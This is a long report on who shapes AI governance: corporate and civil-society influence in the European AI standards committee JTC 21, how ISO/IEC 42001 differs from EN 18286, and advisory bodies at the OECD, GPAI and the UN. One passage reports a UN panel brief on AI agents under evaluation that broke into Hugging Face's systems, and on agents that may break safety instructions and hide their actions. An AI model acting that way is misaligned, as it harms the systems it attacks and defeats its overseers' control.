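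Other groups take part, including Equinet, a network of public equality bodies, and 5Rights, which campaigns for children. ETUC reported that some non-profits, such as SaferAI, attended JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025 as members of national delegations. This gives a group some say over a country's vote if it can persuade the rest of that country's mirror committee.

The civil society participants interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory thought they were improving the protection of fundamental rights in the drafts. Camille Dornier, who had followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, agreed that participation was higher than usual but said its impact would be clear only after the votes. Nobody has published a comparison of these groups' comments with the successive drafts, and the confidentiality rules would make one difficult.

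### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added some whom other posts or speaker profiles described as members. It found 143 people: 54 from companies, 24 from consultancies, 23 from universities and think tanks, 13 from civil society, and 29 with other affiliations. Counting companies and consultancies together, it concluded that corporate interests held 55% of the seats it could identify.

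In March 2025, JTC 21's inclusiveness task group sent participants a questionnaire. The Commission told the Ombudsman that, according to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that only participants and a few officials can access.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Inclusiveness task group |
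|---|---|---|
| Method | LinkedIn and other public pages | Participants' own answers |
| Coverage | 143 of more than 200 experts | Those who replied; the Commission gave no response rate |
| Consultants | Counted with companies | May have described themselves as independent |
| Finding | Companies and consultancies: 55% | Civil society, authorities, academics and independents: more than half |

Both findings could accurately describe the same committee, because the apparent majority can depend on how consultants are classified. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 people, so a majority would be 72. If all 24 consultants called themselves independent, they would make 60 together with the academics and civil society, and another 12 officials or independents from the remaining 29 would complete a majority. If the consultants are grouped with the companies, the academics and civil society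 reach only 65 even with all 29.

Consultants could reasonably be counted in either group. Some are self-employed engineers with no large client, while others work for Deloitte or Ernst & Young, which each had several people on the committee. Consultants do not have to disclose publicly who pays them to attend, whereas the IEEE requires its participants to disclose their employers and sponsors.

Differences in who replied could also explain the gap. In a hypothetical committee of 200 experts, 130 work for companies or consultancies and 70 do not. If 30% of the first group and 70% of the second answered a questionnaire about inclusiveness, there would be 39 replies from the first group and 49 from the second. The second group would make up 56% of the replies but only 35% of the committee. People who care about inclusiveness are probably more likely to answer, although nobody outside the platform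 can check how large this effect was.

Corporate Europe Observatory's method has a similar weakness, because a consultant may well mention JTC 21 work online to attract clients, while a civil servant has less reason to. The organisation saw no reason to expect such a bias. The categories also differ in less obvious ways. For example, ETUC's newsletter lists SBS under civil society, though SBS represents businesses.

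The European Commission had said in January 2025 that industry "still represents the majority of participants" (*Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, 2025). It knew how many experts were registered but had no official statistics on their employers, so this was probably its officials' impression from meetings. Neither figure means that there are many campaigners. The questionnaire's majority includes officials, professors and freelancers, who may have no more in common with a consumer group than with a software company.

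### How insiders say large firms gain influence

The number of experts matters less if a few of them do most of the work. An officer on a national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there followed the subject in practice, and that at most five wrote the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in the field, some anonymously, and they described several ways for a large company to get the text it prefers.

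A company with offices in several countries can join each country's standards body, and can reportedly pay a consultant to join where it has no office. One experienced participant described people from seven countries raising their hands to voice similar opinions when "they all have the same line manager". Dornier also saw an expert from one company defend a comment by a colleague in another country's delegation. This can make one firm's opinion seem widespread in a working group, where a convenor looks for consensus. It can also affect the later vote if the firm persuades several mirror committees. Shrishak said that if he were a large company, he would send his best people to Germany and France and repeat the message everywhere else.

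The second route is to supply text early. According to Shrishak, drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, and a company that already has an internal policy can offer that. If the group adopts it, the company can easily follow the standard, and everyone else has to argue for changes. Drafts from ISO and the IEC can give companies the same advantage. More than a third of JTC 21's planned standards closely resembled international ones, and corporate employees had edited six of the seven international texts for which Corporate Europe Observatory found an editor.

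Microsoft employees also regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position, but one expert said tone and timing still matter, because a delegate can abstain in a way that makes others object. Microsoft's Dublin office hosted a plenary in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November. The Commission replied that the national body chooses the venue and that a university had hosted the plenary after Dublin.

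These accounts show how a company could influence a standard, but they don't identify a clause that changed as a result. Google and Microsoft's written requests on the code of practice were better evidence on this point. The interviewees had also agreed to talk to a campaign group, so they may have been unusually critical of industry. But Hallensleben, who had less reason to be critical, said many participants prefer standards based on best practice to enforceable requirements.

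In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission argued that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. Both points are reasonable, since an engineer who has tested a medical system knows which tests are feasible, and a standard can't protect anyone if developers can't follow it. But the need for expertise doesn't justify letting one company speak through several delegations, or keeping the public from knowing whom a consultant represents.

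### The vote that JTC 21 may skip

JTC 21 fell far behind schedule. By December 2025 the group working on risk management was still reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider decisions on its draft. ETUC reported that the Commission blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical experts.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, hoping to deliver the main standards by the end of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. The boards also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if the national bodies approved it at the enquiry.

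If ANEC asked during the enquiry for a clause requiring developers to publish their bias test results, the committee would normally consider the request and could add the clause before the formal vote. Under the October decision, if enough countries approved the draft at the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without the clause, and JTC 21 would consider ANEC's comment for the next version. Companies could meanwhile rely on the published version if the Commission cited it. JTC 21 is supposed to start on the next version immediately after publication, but given how late the first one is, the wait could be long.

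The change affects voters and non-voters differently. A national body that wants the same clause as ANEC can vote against the draft at the enquiry and, if enough others do the same, force the committee to revise it. ANEC can only comment, and the committee no longer has to deal with its comment before publication. The public is in the same position, since the enquiry is the main chance for people outside the committee to see a draft and respond.

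ANEC also has experts in every working group, so it can still ask for the clause before the enquiry begins. The committee could also have rejected the request under the normal procedure. CEN and CENELEC said they had consulted the Annex III organisations about the package, but did not say whether those organisations had agreed to it. The Commission planned to assess the requested drafts before enquiry, which makes sense if there may be no later round to correct them. EN 18286, on quality management, was the first to reach enquiry, which closed in January 2026.

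The smaller drafting group is made up of experts who were already active. They are best placed to finish a draft quickly, but they are also more likely than other experts to have an employer who pays for their time. CEN and CENELEC did not name the group's members when they announced it.

### Confidentiality and the Ombudsman's decision

Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the organisations taking part. Their code of conduct also forbids participants who use information that is not in the official minutes to reveal other participants' identities or affiliations without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted this clause without those limits. At least one participant understood the rules to mean that they could not even discuss who was on the committee.

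In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of working group 2. The Commission answered in August that it did not receive the minutes directly and had no record of the affiliations. Some of its officials could log in to the platform where JTC 21 posts its minutes, but the platform identifies each expert only by the national body that appointed them, so the Commission could not use it to find out who employed them.

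The campaign group had already complained to the European Ombudsman in July. The Ombudsman, Anjinho (2025), opened an inquiry on 26 September and asked to inspect the Commission's documents. The dispute was partly about when a standard becomes law. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in access to them. The Commission argued that this applies only after it has cited a standard, so drafts and minutes remain confidential. It also said that it must refuse disclosure because releasing the documents would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. In a letter dated 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), Anjinho noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also extend to minutes and lists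 of participants.

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, which cover balanced membership, conflicts of interest and transparency. The Commission objected that experts would have to declare they had no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone from an AI company. This objection is not very convincing, because the Commission's conflict rule did not keep company representatives out of the expert group that wrote the 2019 ethics guidelines. CEN and CENELEC could also publish each expert's employer without excluding anyone.

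Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, gave the standards a meaningful review before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. She also encouraged the Commission to use its available means to press the standards bodies for more transparency, and made several suggestions.

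The decision covers only the Commission's conduct, because the Ombudsman has no authority over private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC. It does not establish which count of JTC 21 is right or whether companies got the clauses they wanted. The Commission can ignore the suggestions, but it was already proposing to change the law that governs the standards bodies.

### The October 2026 reform proposal

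The Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation on 6 October 2026 to replace Regulation 1025/2012. Its main purpose is speed. The Commission estimates that the measures would reduce the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The proposal would:

- set clearer deadlines for standards that the Commission requests
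- clarify when the Commission may use "common specifications", meaning technical rules that it adopts itself, as a fallback
- let companies use interim documents to help show compliance while a full standard is unfinished
- let other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised
- oblige European and national standards bodies to ensure effective participation by small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities
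- add transparency and accountability requirements, and make standards developed under EU law free to read

The obligation on national bodies could matter most for membership, because the mirror committees decide how countries vote. If a rule made mirror committees in EU countries recruit more than a couple of civil society members, those groups would gain some influence over votes, which they would not get from more seats on JTC 21. But "effective participation" could mean little more than an invitation, and the people invited would still need time and money to attend.

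Common specifications would take the decision away from the national bodies. The Commission can already adopt them under the AI Act, though in February 2026 it was not planning to. A credible threat to adopt them might make JTC 21's members settle their disputes sooner, as the threat of a strict default rule might have done in the US facial recognition talks. It could equally encourage delay by anyone who expects to prefer the Commission's version.

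Supporters and critics of the proposal do not divide neatly into industry and civil society. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed it on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology, and expected open-source communities to benefit significantly. SBS and two other small-business associations supported the aim of modernising the system but feared that the text would limit their role to standards the Commission requests. According to EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), they also worried that free standards would be paid for with the money that sends their experts to meetings. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), they called on 3 December for stronger representation of small firms.

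ANEC, the consumer organisation, wants the Commission to keep final responsibility for whether standards respect fundamental rights, and to set up a permanent multidisciplinary team to assess them. It also insists that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness. Faster procedures might help groups like ANEC, because the Commission's evaluation of the current law found that long procedures, and the cost of following them, were among the main obstacles to their participation. But speed would do little for these groups if standards bodies met their deadlines as JTC 21 tried to, by giving the drafting to a few experts and leaving late comments for the next version. Parliament and the national governments have yet to agree on the proposal.

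## One subject in two committees: the ISO and European AI management standards

European standards committees often adopt an international standard instead of writing their own. In December 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of ISO or IEC texts, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. That month, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organisation should manage its AI. The European committees could have adopted it for the AI Act but wrote EN 18286 instead, which CEN and CENELEC approved in June 2026.

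Both documents describe a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks that an organisation uses to control its work. Comparing them is therefore a fairly good way to see whether different members write different rules. The comparison is limited because the two committees also had different jobs.

### Countries, officers and employers

SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and the IEC, developed ISO/IEC 42001. It first met in Beijing in April 2018. An archived ISO page shows 31 participating countries in December 2020. By September 2025 there were 49, plus 26 observing countries and more than 800 experts, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). Under the ISO/IEC voting rules, if all 49 participating countries voted on a draft and no observers did, 13 votes against would defeat it.

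The business plan lists the committee's officers by country, not by employer. The five main working groups look fairly balanced by country, with two convenors from Ireland and one each from the United States, Japan and China. The chair, Wael William Diab, is listed under the United States, whose national body also runs the secretariat. Corporate Europe Observatory identified him in early 2025 as a vice-president in Huawei's research arm. It also found that the convenors included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia, and a consultant who had worked for Microsoft for 17 years. Diab's term runs until the end of 2027, according to ISO.

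Nobody has published a breakdown of the 800 experts by employer, so Corporate Europe Observatory relied on a 2004 study of ISO as a whole, in which industry and consultants made up half the participants and non-profits 3%. People who had worked in both committees told it that SC 42 was almost exclusively large technology companies, but outsiders can't check this. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 AI standards experts, partly because so little public data exists on who proposes and drafts standards. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) notes that the resolutions passed unanimously unless otherwise stated, so plenary decisions show little about who wanted something else.

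Some public-interest groups have access as non-voting liaisons. ISO's list of liaisons includes Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, Small Business Standards and the Partnership on AI. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law can take part at working group level. The consumer body ANEC, which is active in JTC 21, is not on the list. Dornier, formerly of BEUC, said that the EU-funded groups had no automatic right to join ISO and IEC work, and that joining would double the resources they needed.

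In 2024, SC 42 listed closer contact with consumer and societal interests as a challenge. A year later it reported the challenge resolved, citing a project proposed by the OECD, an initial work plan with the World Economic Forum, and a 15% rise in the number of countries taking part. These changes may well bring in new perspectives, but neither the OECD nor the World Economic Forum represents consumers.

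### Chinese and American firms

Research on power in SC 42 has mostly focused on countries, especially China. Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that China took part in 465 ISO committees and subcommittees in 2005 and 668 in 2021, when it ranked third behind the UK and Germany. SESEC (2026), a project that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, reports that more than 100 Chinese experts had registered in SC 42 by 2025. That is roughly one expert in eight. The Chinese experts had led the publication of six international standards and were leading work on five more.

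SESEC also reports that Chinese experts convene two of the working groups, on data and on computing methods. SC 42's own plan from September 2025 lists an American as convenor of the data group, so either the convenor has since changed or one of the lists is wrong. China's mirror committee wants more such posts. According to SESEC (2025), it also plans to submit more proposals to SC 42 and turn Chinese standards into international ones.

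American companies have had a less steady presence in international standards work. After the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its export blacklist in May 2019, many US companies stopped attending groups that included Huawei because they thought it was no longer legal, according to Carnegie Endowment (2021). The US mirror committee for SC 42 now lists IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia among its participants, along with less obvious ones such as John Deere and the health company Kaiser Permanente (INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*).

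Counting by country can mislead when a company works through more than one. Huawei briefed China's mirror committee on progress in SC 42 in spring 2026, according to SESEC (2026). If Corporate Europe Observatory is right about Diab's employer, Huawei has had people working on both the Chinese and the American sides. But headcounts and posts show only that these firms had a chance to influence the texts. None of this research traces a clause of ISO/IEC 42001 to a Chinese or American company.

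### What each standard requires

An organisation that wants ISO/IEC 42001 certification must set objectives for its use of AI, assess risks, apply suitable controls and keep improving its management system. The standard contains 38 controls grouped under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). The organisation decides which controls it needs and justifies leaving out the rest, and an outside auditor checks the result.

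| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Mainly organisations that put high-risk AI systems on the EU market or into service |
| Purpose | Good management of AI in general | Compliance with Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management |
| Main meaning of risk | Effects of uncertainty on the organisation's objectives | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights |
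| Source of limits on acceptable risk | The organisation, its contracts and local law | The AI Act |
| Main reward for following it | A certificate to show customers | Easier proof of compliance with the Act |

Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory that 42001 is about how an organisation works, while the AI Act is about products. The contrast is real, but Article 17 of the Act also regulates organisations. It requires companies to have written procedures covering design, testing, data, incident reports and other matters, and EN 18286 is a management standard too. Article 17's procedures have to ensure that the company's high-risk systems comply with the Act, which is not the purpose of the procedures under 42001. A company could therefore run an excellent management system under 42001 and still sell a product that fails the Act's requirements.

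Standards also use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An expert who worked in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that requirements cost industry a lot of money, and that lobbying had often limited ISO and IEC standards to recommendations. A standard containing only recommendations is of little use for the AI Act, because a company can follow it without taking any specific action.

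This complaint fits 42001 less well than some of SC 42's other work, since 42001 does set requirements, though some of the detail is in separate guidance. An organisation must assess the impact of a system that could seriously affect people or society, but ISO/IEC 42005 only gives advice on how to do this. EN 18286 also mixes requirements and guidance, according to the iTeh Standards catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence*.

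The largest difference is in the meaning of risk. ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the effect can be good or bad, so a product launch that might earn more than expected is a risk. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Its rules on high-risk systems concern harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

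### A profitable but biased hiring tool

Suppose a company earns €2 million a year from a hiring tool. Employers use it on 4,000 equally qualified applicants, 2,000 from each of two ethnic groups. The tool shortlists 40% of the first group and 25% of the second, so 300 fewer people from the second group get interviews. Correcting the tool would cost €400,000. The company thinks there is a 5% chance that the bias will lead to a lawsuit costing it €3 million, an expected cost of €150,000.

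If the company considers only the risk to its own objectives, it will not correct the tool, because the correction costs more than the expected loss from a lawsuit. Correcting it would save money only if the chance of a lawsuit rose above about 13%. The 300 applicants count in this calculation only because they could cause trouble for the company. If most rejected applicants never learn why they were rejected, severe bias could still look like a small risk.

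Under the AI Act's definition, the company starts from the harm to the applicants, which is close to certain. The Act requires the company to eliminate or reduce such risks through design as far as technically feasible, and any remaining risk must be acceptable. Because the Act sets no figure for acceptable bias, a vague standard could still let the company stop after narrowing the gap a little, but it could not justify the remaining gap by pointing to the €2 million in revenue.

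This example is somewhat unfair to ISO/IEC 42001. A hiring tool can seriously affect people, so a certified company would have to do the impact assessment, and a careful company would discover the 300 applicants. It might then correct the tool because fairness is one of its objectives. Discrimination law also applies whichever standard the company follows. But unlike the AI Act, 42001 largely leaves the company to decide how much weight to give the applicants against its other objectives.

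### The push to reuse 42001

According to the expert who worked in both committees, the United States and large technology companies pressed hard for JTC 21 to use 42001 when it took up quality management. A multinational has reason to prefer one certificate that works everywhere. Roberts and Ziosi report that take-up of international AI standards is generally low, but that 42001 is an exception, with users including Anthropic and Infosys. Supporters also had a formal argument, because agreements between the European and international bodies give priority to international standards that meet European legal and market requirements.

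Opponents argued that 42001 did not meet them. The expert said ISO's definition of risk would have let companies inappropriately "balance off profit against human rights". JTC 21 eventually agreed to start a European project and go through the international text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act.

Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the dispute delayed the start of work by over a year. Some of its interviewees suspected that large technology companies wanted such delays, to keep the work at the international level. That may be true, but the companies that supported adopting 42001 unchanged were not simply stalling, because that would have been the quickest option. The EU has since amended the AI Act, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late standards as one reason complying had become more burdensome than expected.

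The European Commission sided with the opponents, telling the European Ombudsman in its reply that it had assessed 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17. It found "foundational differences" between the standard's and the Act's concepts of risk, and between the aims of their management systems. It had already told Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025 that ISO understood risk as organisational risk.

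CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) announced the approval of EN 18286 in June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission then cited the standard in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the Commission announced the citation five days later.

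According to the June announcement, ANEC's experts had contributed "from the beginning", advocating clear requirements that would strengthen consumer protection and accountability. This does not show that ANEC got the requirements it wanted. The announcement names no clause that ANEC proposed and no earlier wording that it got changed.

### Members, mandate or review

The simplest explanation for the differences between the two texts is that different people wrote them. JTC 21 includes EU-funded groups that represent consumers, workers and small firms, while insiders say SC 42 consists almost entirely of large technology companies.

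But the two committees' memberships overlapped. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Marta Janczarski of Microsoft was the editor of both 42001 and the European quality management project. The national bodies of France, Ireland and Italy are members of CEN and have supplied officers to SC 42. The expert who worked in both committees said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged ISO's definition of risk until it came up in JTC 21, where the text had to serve a law. This is one anonymous person's memory, but it suggests that some people accepted the definition in SC 42 and objected to it in JTC 21.

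SC 42 also took its approach to risk from ISO. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that 42001 follows the same structure as other ISO management standards, such as those on information security and quality, and ISO expects its committees to use its definition of risk. A few more consumer groups in SC 42 might have won stronger controls, but they would have had trouble changing a definition that ISO uses far beyond AI.

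The legal mandate better explains why the two standards treat risk differently. The Commission asked JTC 21 for standards for showing compliance with the AI Act, which protects health, safety and fundamental rights. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the companion standard on risk management has to cover fundamental rights however its drafters approach the task. SC 42 had no such instruction. It was writing for dozens of countries with different laws, and it published 42001 before the EU had adopted the Act.

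If the mandate is the main cause, JTC 21 should be willing to reuse international texts on subjects where the meaning of risk matters less. The planned European set does include joint ISO/IEC texts on logging what an AI system does and on evaluating systems that process language. The members and the Commission's powers are the same for these as for quality management. The comparison is imperfect, though, because consumer groups and companies probably care less about the format of a log, so the members may have had little to argue about.

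The third explanation is the Commission's review. If nobody had been checking, JTC 21 might have read its mandate generously and decided that 42001 was close enough. The Commission's ruling is the clearest documented obstacle to that. The Commission could also refuse to cite the finished standard, which would have left companies without the legal benefit they wanted from it.

The effects of the Commission's mandate and its review are hard to separate, because the Commission wrote the request and then judged whether the drafts met it. Knowing the order of events would help. If JTC 21 agreed to go line by line before officials rejected 42001, its members were applying the mandate themselves. If they agreed afterwards, they may only have accepted that the Commission would not cite anything else. Both the agreement and the Commission's objection date from January 2025 or earlier, but it isn't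 clear from public accounts which came first.

Members could still have mattered in the dispute. Some people in JTC 21 resisted the push for 42001, and if they hadn't, the committee might have sent the Commission a lightly edited copy of it. The Commission would probably have rejected that copy, so the opponents may have mostly saved time, with less effect on the final meaning of risk. ANEC and the other funded groups may also have improved particular clauses that neither the Act nor the Commission dictated.

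Testing that would require the comments on EN 18286, the names of the organisations that made them, and the drafts from before and after the comments. Even if CEN and CENELEC open their files in response to the request in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a full comparison would also need SC 42's files, and its working documents are available only to people with an ISO account.

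## Advisory bodies at the OECD, the United Nations and the EU

Consumer groups on JTC 21 have no vote, but the committee writes the standards. Advisory bodies can only send a proposal or report to governments or the European Commission, which are free to ignore it. An advisory body's members influence an outcome only if someone with power acts because of their advice.

### The OECD group behind the 2019 principles

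The OECD's principles on AI, which ministers adopted in May 2019, are the best example of advice that travelled. A committee of government delegates agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group that would work out what such principles should cover. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, according to the OECD (2024). National delegations nominated experts, and so did the OECD's standing advisory committees for outside interests, as the trade union committee explained in TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. A list published by the OECD names 55 members:

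| Route into the group | Members |
|---|---|
| National delegations and the European Commission | 33 |
| Business advisory committee | 4 |
| Trade union advisory committee | 2 |
| Civil society advisory committee | 2 |
| Internet technical advisory committee | 1 |
| Invited experts | 13 |

Governments and the Commission nominated 33 of the group's members (60%), although at least six of the 33 worked at universities or research institutes. The invited experts included people from DeepMind, OpenAI, Harvard and MIT, and two from small non-profits. One US delegate came from NTIA, the agency that had hosted the facial recognition talks. Marc Rotenberg held one of the two civil society seats. He later founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which protested against its exclusion from drafting the Council of Europe treaty.

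The group's chair, the South Korean vice-minister Wonki Min, also chaired the government committee that would receive its proposal, and many of the group's members worked for the governments they were advising. These ties probably made the proposal easier to accept, but they also make the group a poor test of whether outsiders can persuade a government.

The OECD Council, which consists of ambassadors from the member countries and the Commission, made the final decision, as the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024) explains. In a later meeting agenda, the OECD wrote that the group's proposal "formed the basis" for the principles, which could mean that governments copied it or rewrote most of it. Comparing the proposal with the adopted text would show what governments changed, but not which group members asked for the clauses that survived.

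In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China and other countries outside the OECD, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's principles. The OECD's definition of an AI system later became part of binding law. One of the expert group's subgroups, led by a Mexican regulator and a Slovenian researcher, had worked on the question "What is AI". The 2019 principles described a system that pursues "human-defined objectives". In 2023 the OECD's governments changed this to "explicit or implicit objectives", and EU legislators used the new phrase in the AI Act, where the definition determines which products the law covers.

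An expert subgroup's definition thus reached an EU law, but with changed wording. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, follows the definition from the OECD through the AI Act to the UN and argues that successive versions have obscured the role of human designers. If he is right, the experts' text was influential mainly as a starting point that later drafters could edit.

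In July 2019 the same government committee set up a permanent network of experts, with representatives from 30 countries, the Commission and the four advisory committees. According to the OECD's *About AIGO*, that network is now an "informal advisory group" to a working party on AI, which uses the same initials as the old expert group.

### The Global Partnership on AI

Fifteen founding members, including Canada, France, the United States and the EU, launched the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020 to bring governments and experts together on practical projects. Its experts initially worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. They published reports and tools but could not bind member governments.

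One of its projects may have influenced the EU's AI Act. In 2023, experts in the responsible AI group proposed requiring developers to provide a reliable way of detecting a generative model's output before releasing the model to the public. The Act, adopted the following year, requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable and detectable form. However, EU legislators could also have taken the idea from elsewhere. China had already introduced labelling rules, large US companies promised the White House in July 2023 that they would develop watermarks, and PAI's framework recommended similar disclosure. A negotiating document that cited the group's proposal would be better evidence of influence than the resemblance.

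The Partnership merged with the OECD in 2024, according to *AI Governance* (2025) by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique. The two had also run a public consultation on AI risks. Renaissance Numérique says that participants in consultations like this rarely get feedback on how officials used their responses. Without that feedback, even participants can't tell whether their advice had an effect.

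### Forty experts at the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual discussion of AI governance. Under the resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.

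States changed these limits several times during negotiations. The June draft (United Nations, 2025) limited how many members could share a nationality and required the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. A mid-July draft (United Nations, 2025) omitted both provisions and instead limited how many members could share an affiliation. The final text includes both limits and restores due consideration for governments' nominees.

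Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute behind such changes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominations and some role in guiding the panel, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The restored phrase looks like a weak, partial win for the developing countries, because the Secretary-General could consider a nominee and still choose someone else.

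The nationality limit guarantees at least 20 nationalities. It also restricts Americans and Chinese, whose countries are home to most of the leading AI developers, to a combined four of the 40 seats. Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* warned that the limits could exclude world-class talent. The affiliation limit prevents any one company from taking more than two seats, but 20 companies could still fill the panel with two members each.

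Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large US technology company. At least two of them must have a nationality other than American. As with Huawei's staff in SC 42, a rule about countries does little to limit companies that employ people from many countries.

### The vote on the panel

Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 seats on the Scientific Panel on AI, according to Inquirer. The Secretary-General then recommended a single list. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reported that the list included two Americans and two Germans.

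Appointments like these often pass without a vote, but the United States asked for one. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote.

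The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated, saying that he had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a large state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not vote against one person without voting against the other 39. The Secretary-General's position was much like that of the drafter who offers the twelve-seat committee a single text.

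Britain voted in favour but asked the new members to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules. According to Oweke, the resolution had left these rules open because governments could not agree on them. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a plenary of all member states decides the procedures, and governments approve the summaries line by line. That gives governments a reason to accept the findings later, but an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years.

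### What the panel has published

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI works much faster. It published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence before they act but may get it too late. The co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist, and Yoshua Bengio, who was also one of the thirteen drafters of the EU's code of practice.

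In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the accompanying statement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been neglected. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

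A committee that needed 193 governments to approve its text would probably not have published this brief within a few months. The drawbacks of this speed are that thematic briefs get less scientific review than the annual reports, as Oweke points out, and that no government has committed itself to the findings.

It is too early to tell whether either document has influenced a decision, and the panel's mandate will make this hard to establish later. States asked for annual reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel isn't supposed to request particular rules, and researchers will have no list of demands to compare with later laws. They will have to look for governments that cite a finding as a reason for acting, and then ask whether those governments would have acted anyway. For example, the European Commission sent developers its first formal questions about safety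 in August, before the brief came out, so the brief can't have prompted them.

### Two days in Geneva

The UN's other new body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts delegations from 163 countries. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) puts the number of people at 2,200, CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* at more than 3,000, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) at more than 4,200. Some of these figures may be for registrations and others for attendance. CADE also reports that more than 1,000 organisations other than governments took part.

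Campaign groups, companies and universities could attend if the UN accredited them, but individuals could not attend in a purely personal capacity, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A United Nations transcript shows that states and other participants had to sign up in advance to speak in the thematic sessions. Groups could also send written suggestions beforehand. Civil society supplied the largest share of these, and more than half came from Asia and Africa, according to Aneja and Gupta (2026) in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

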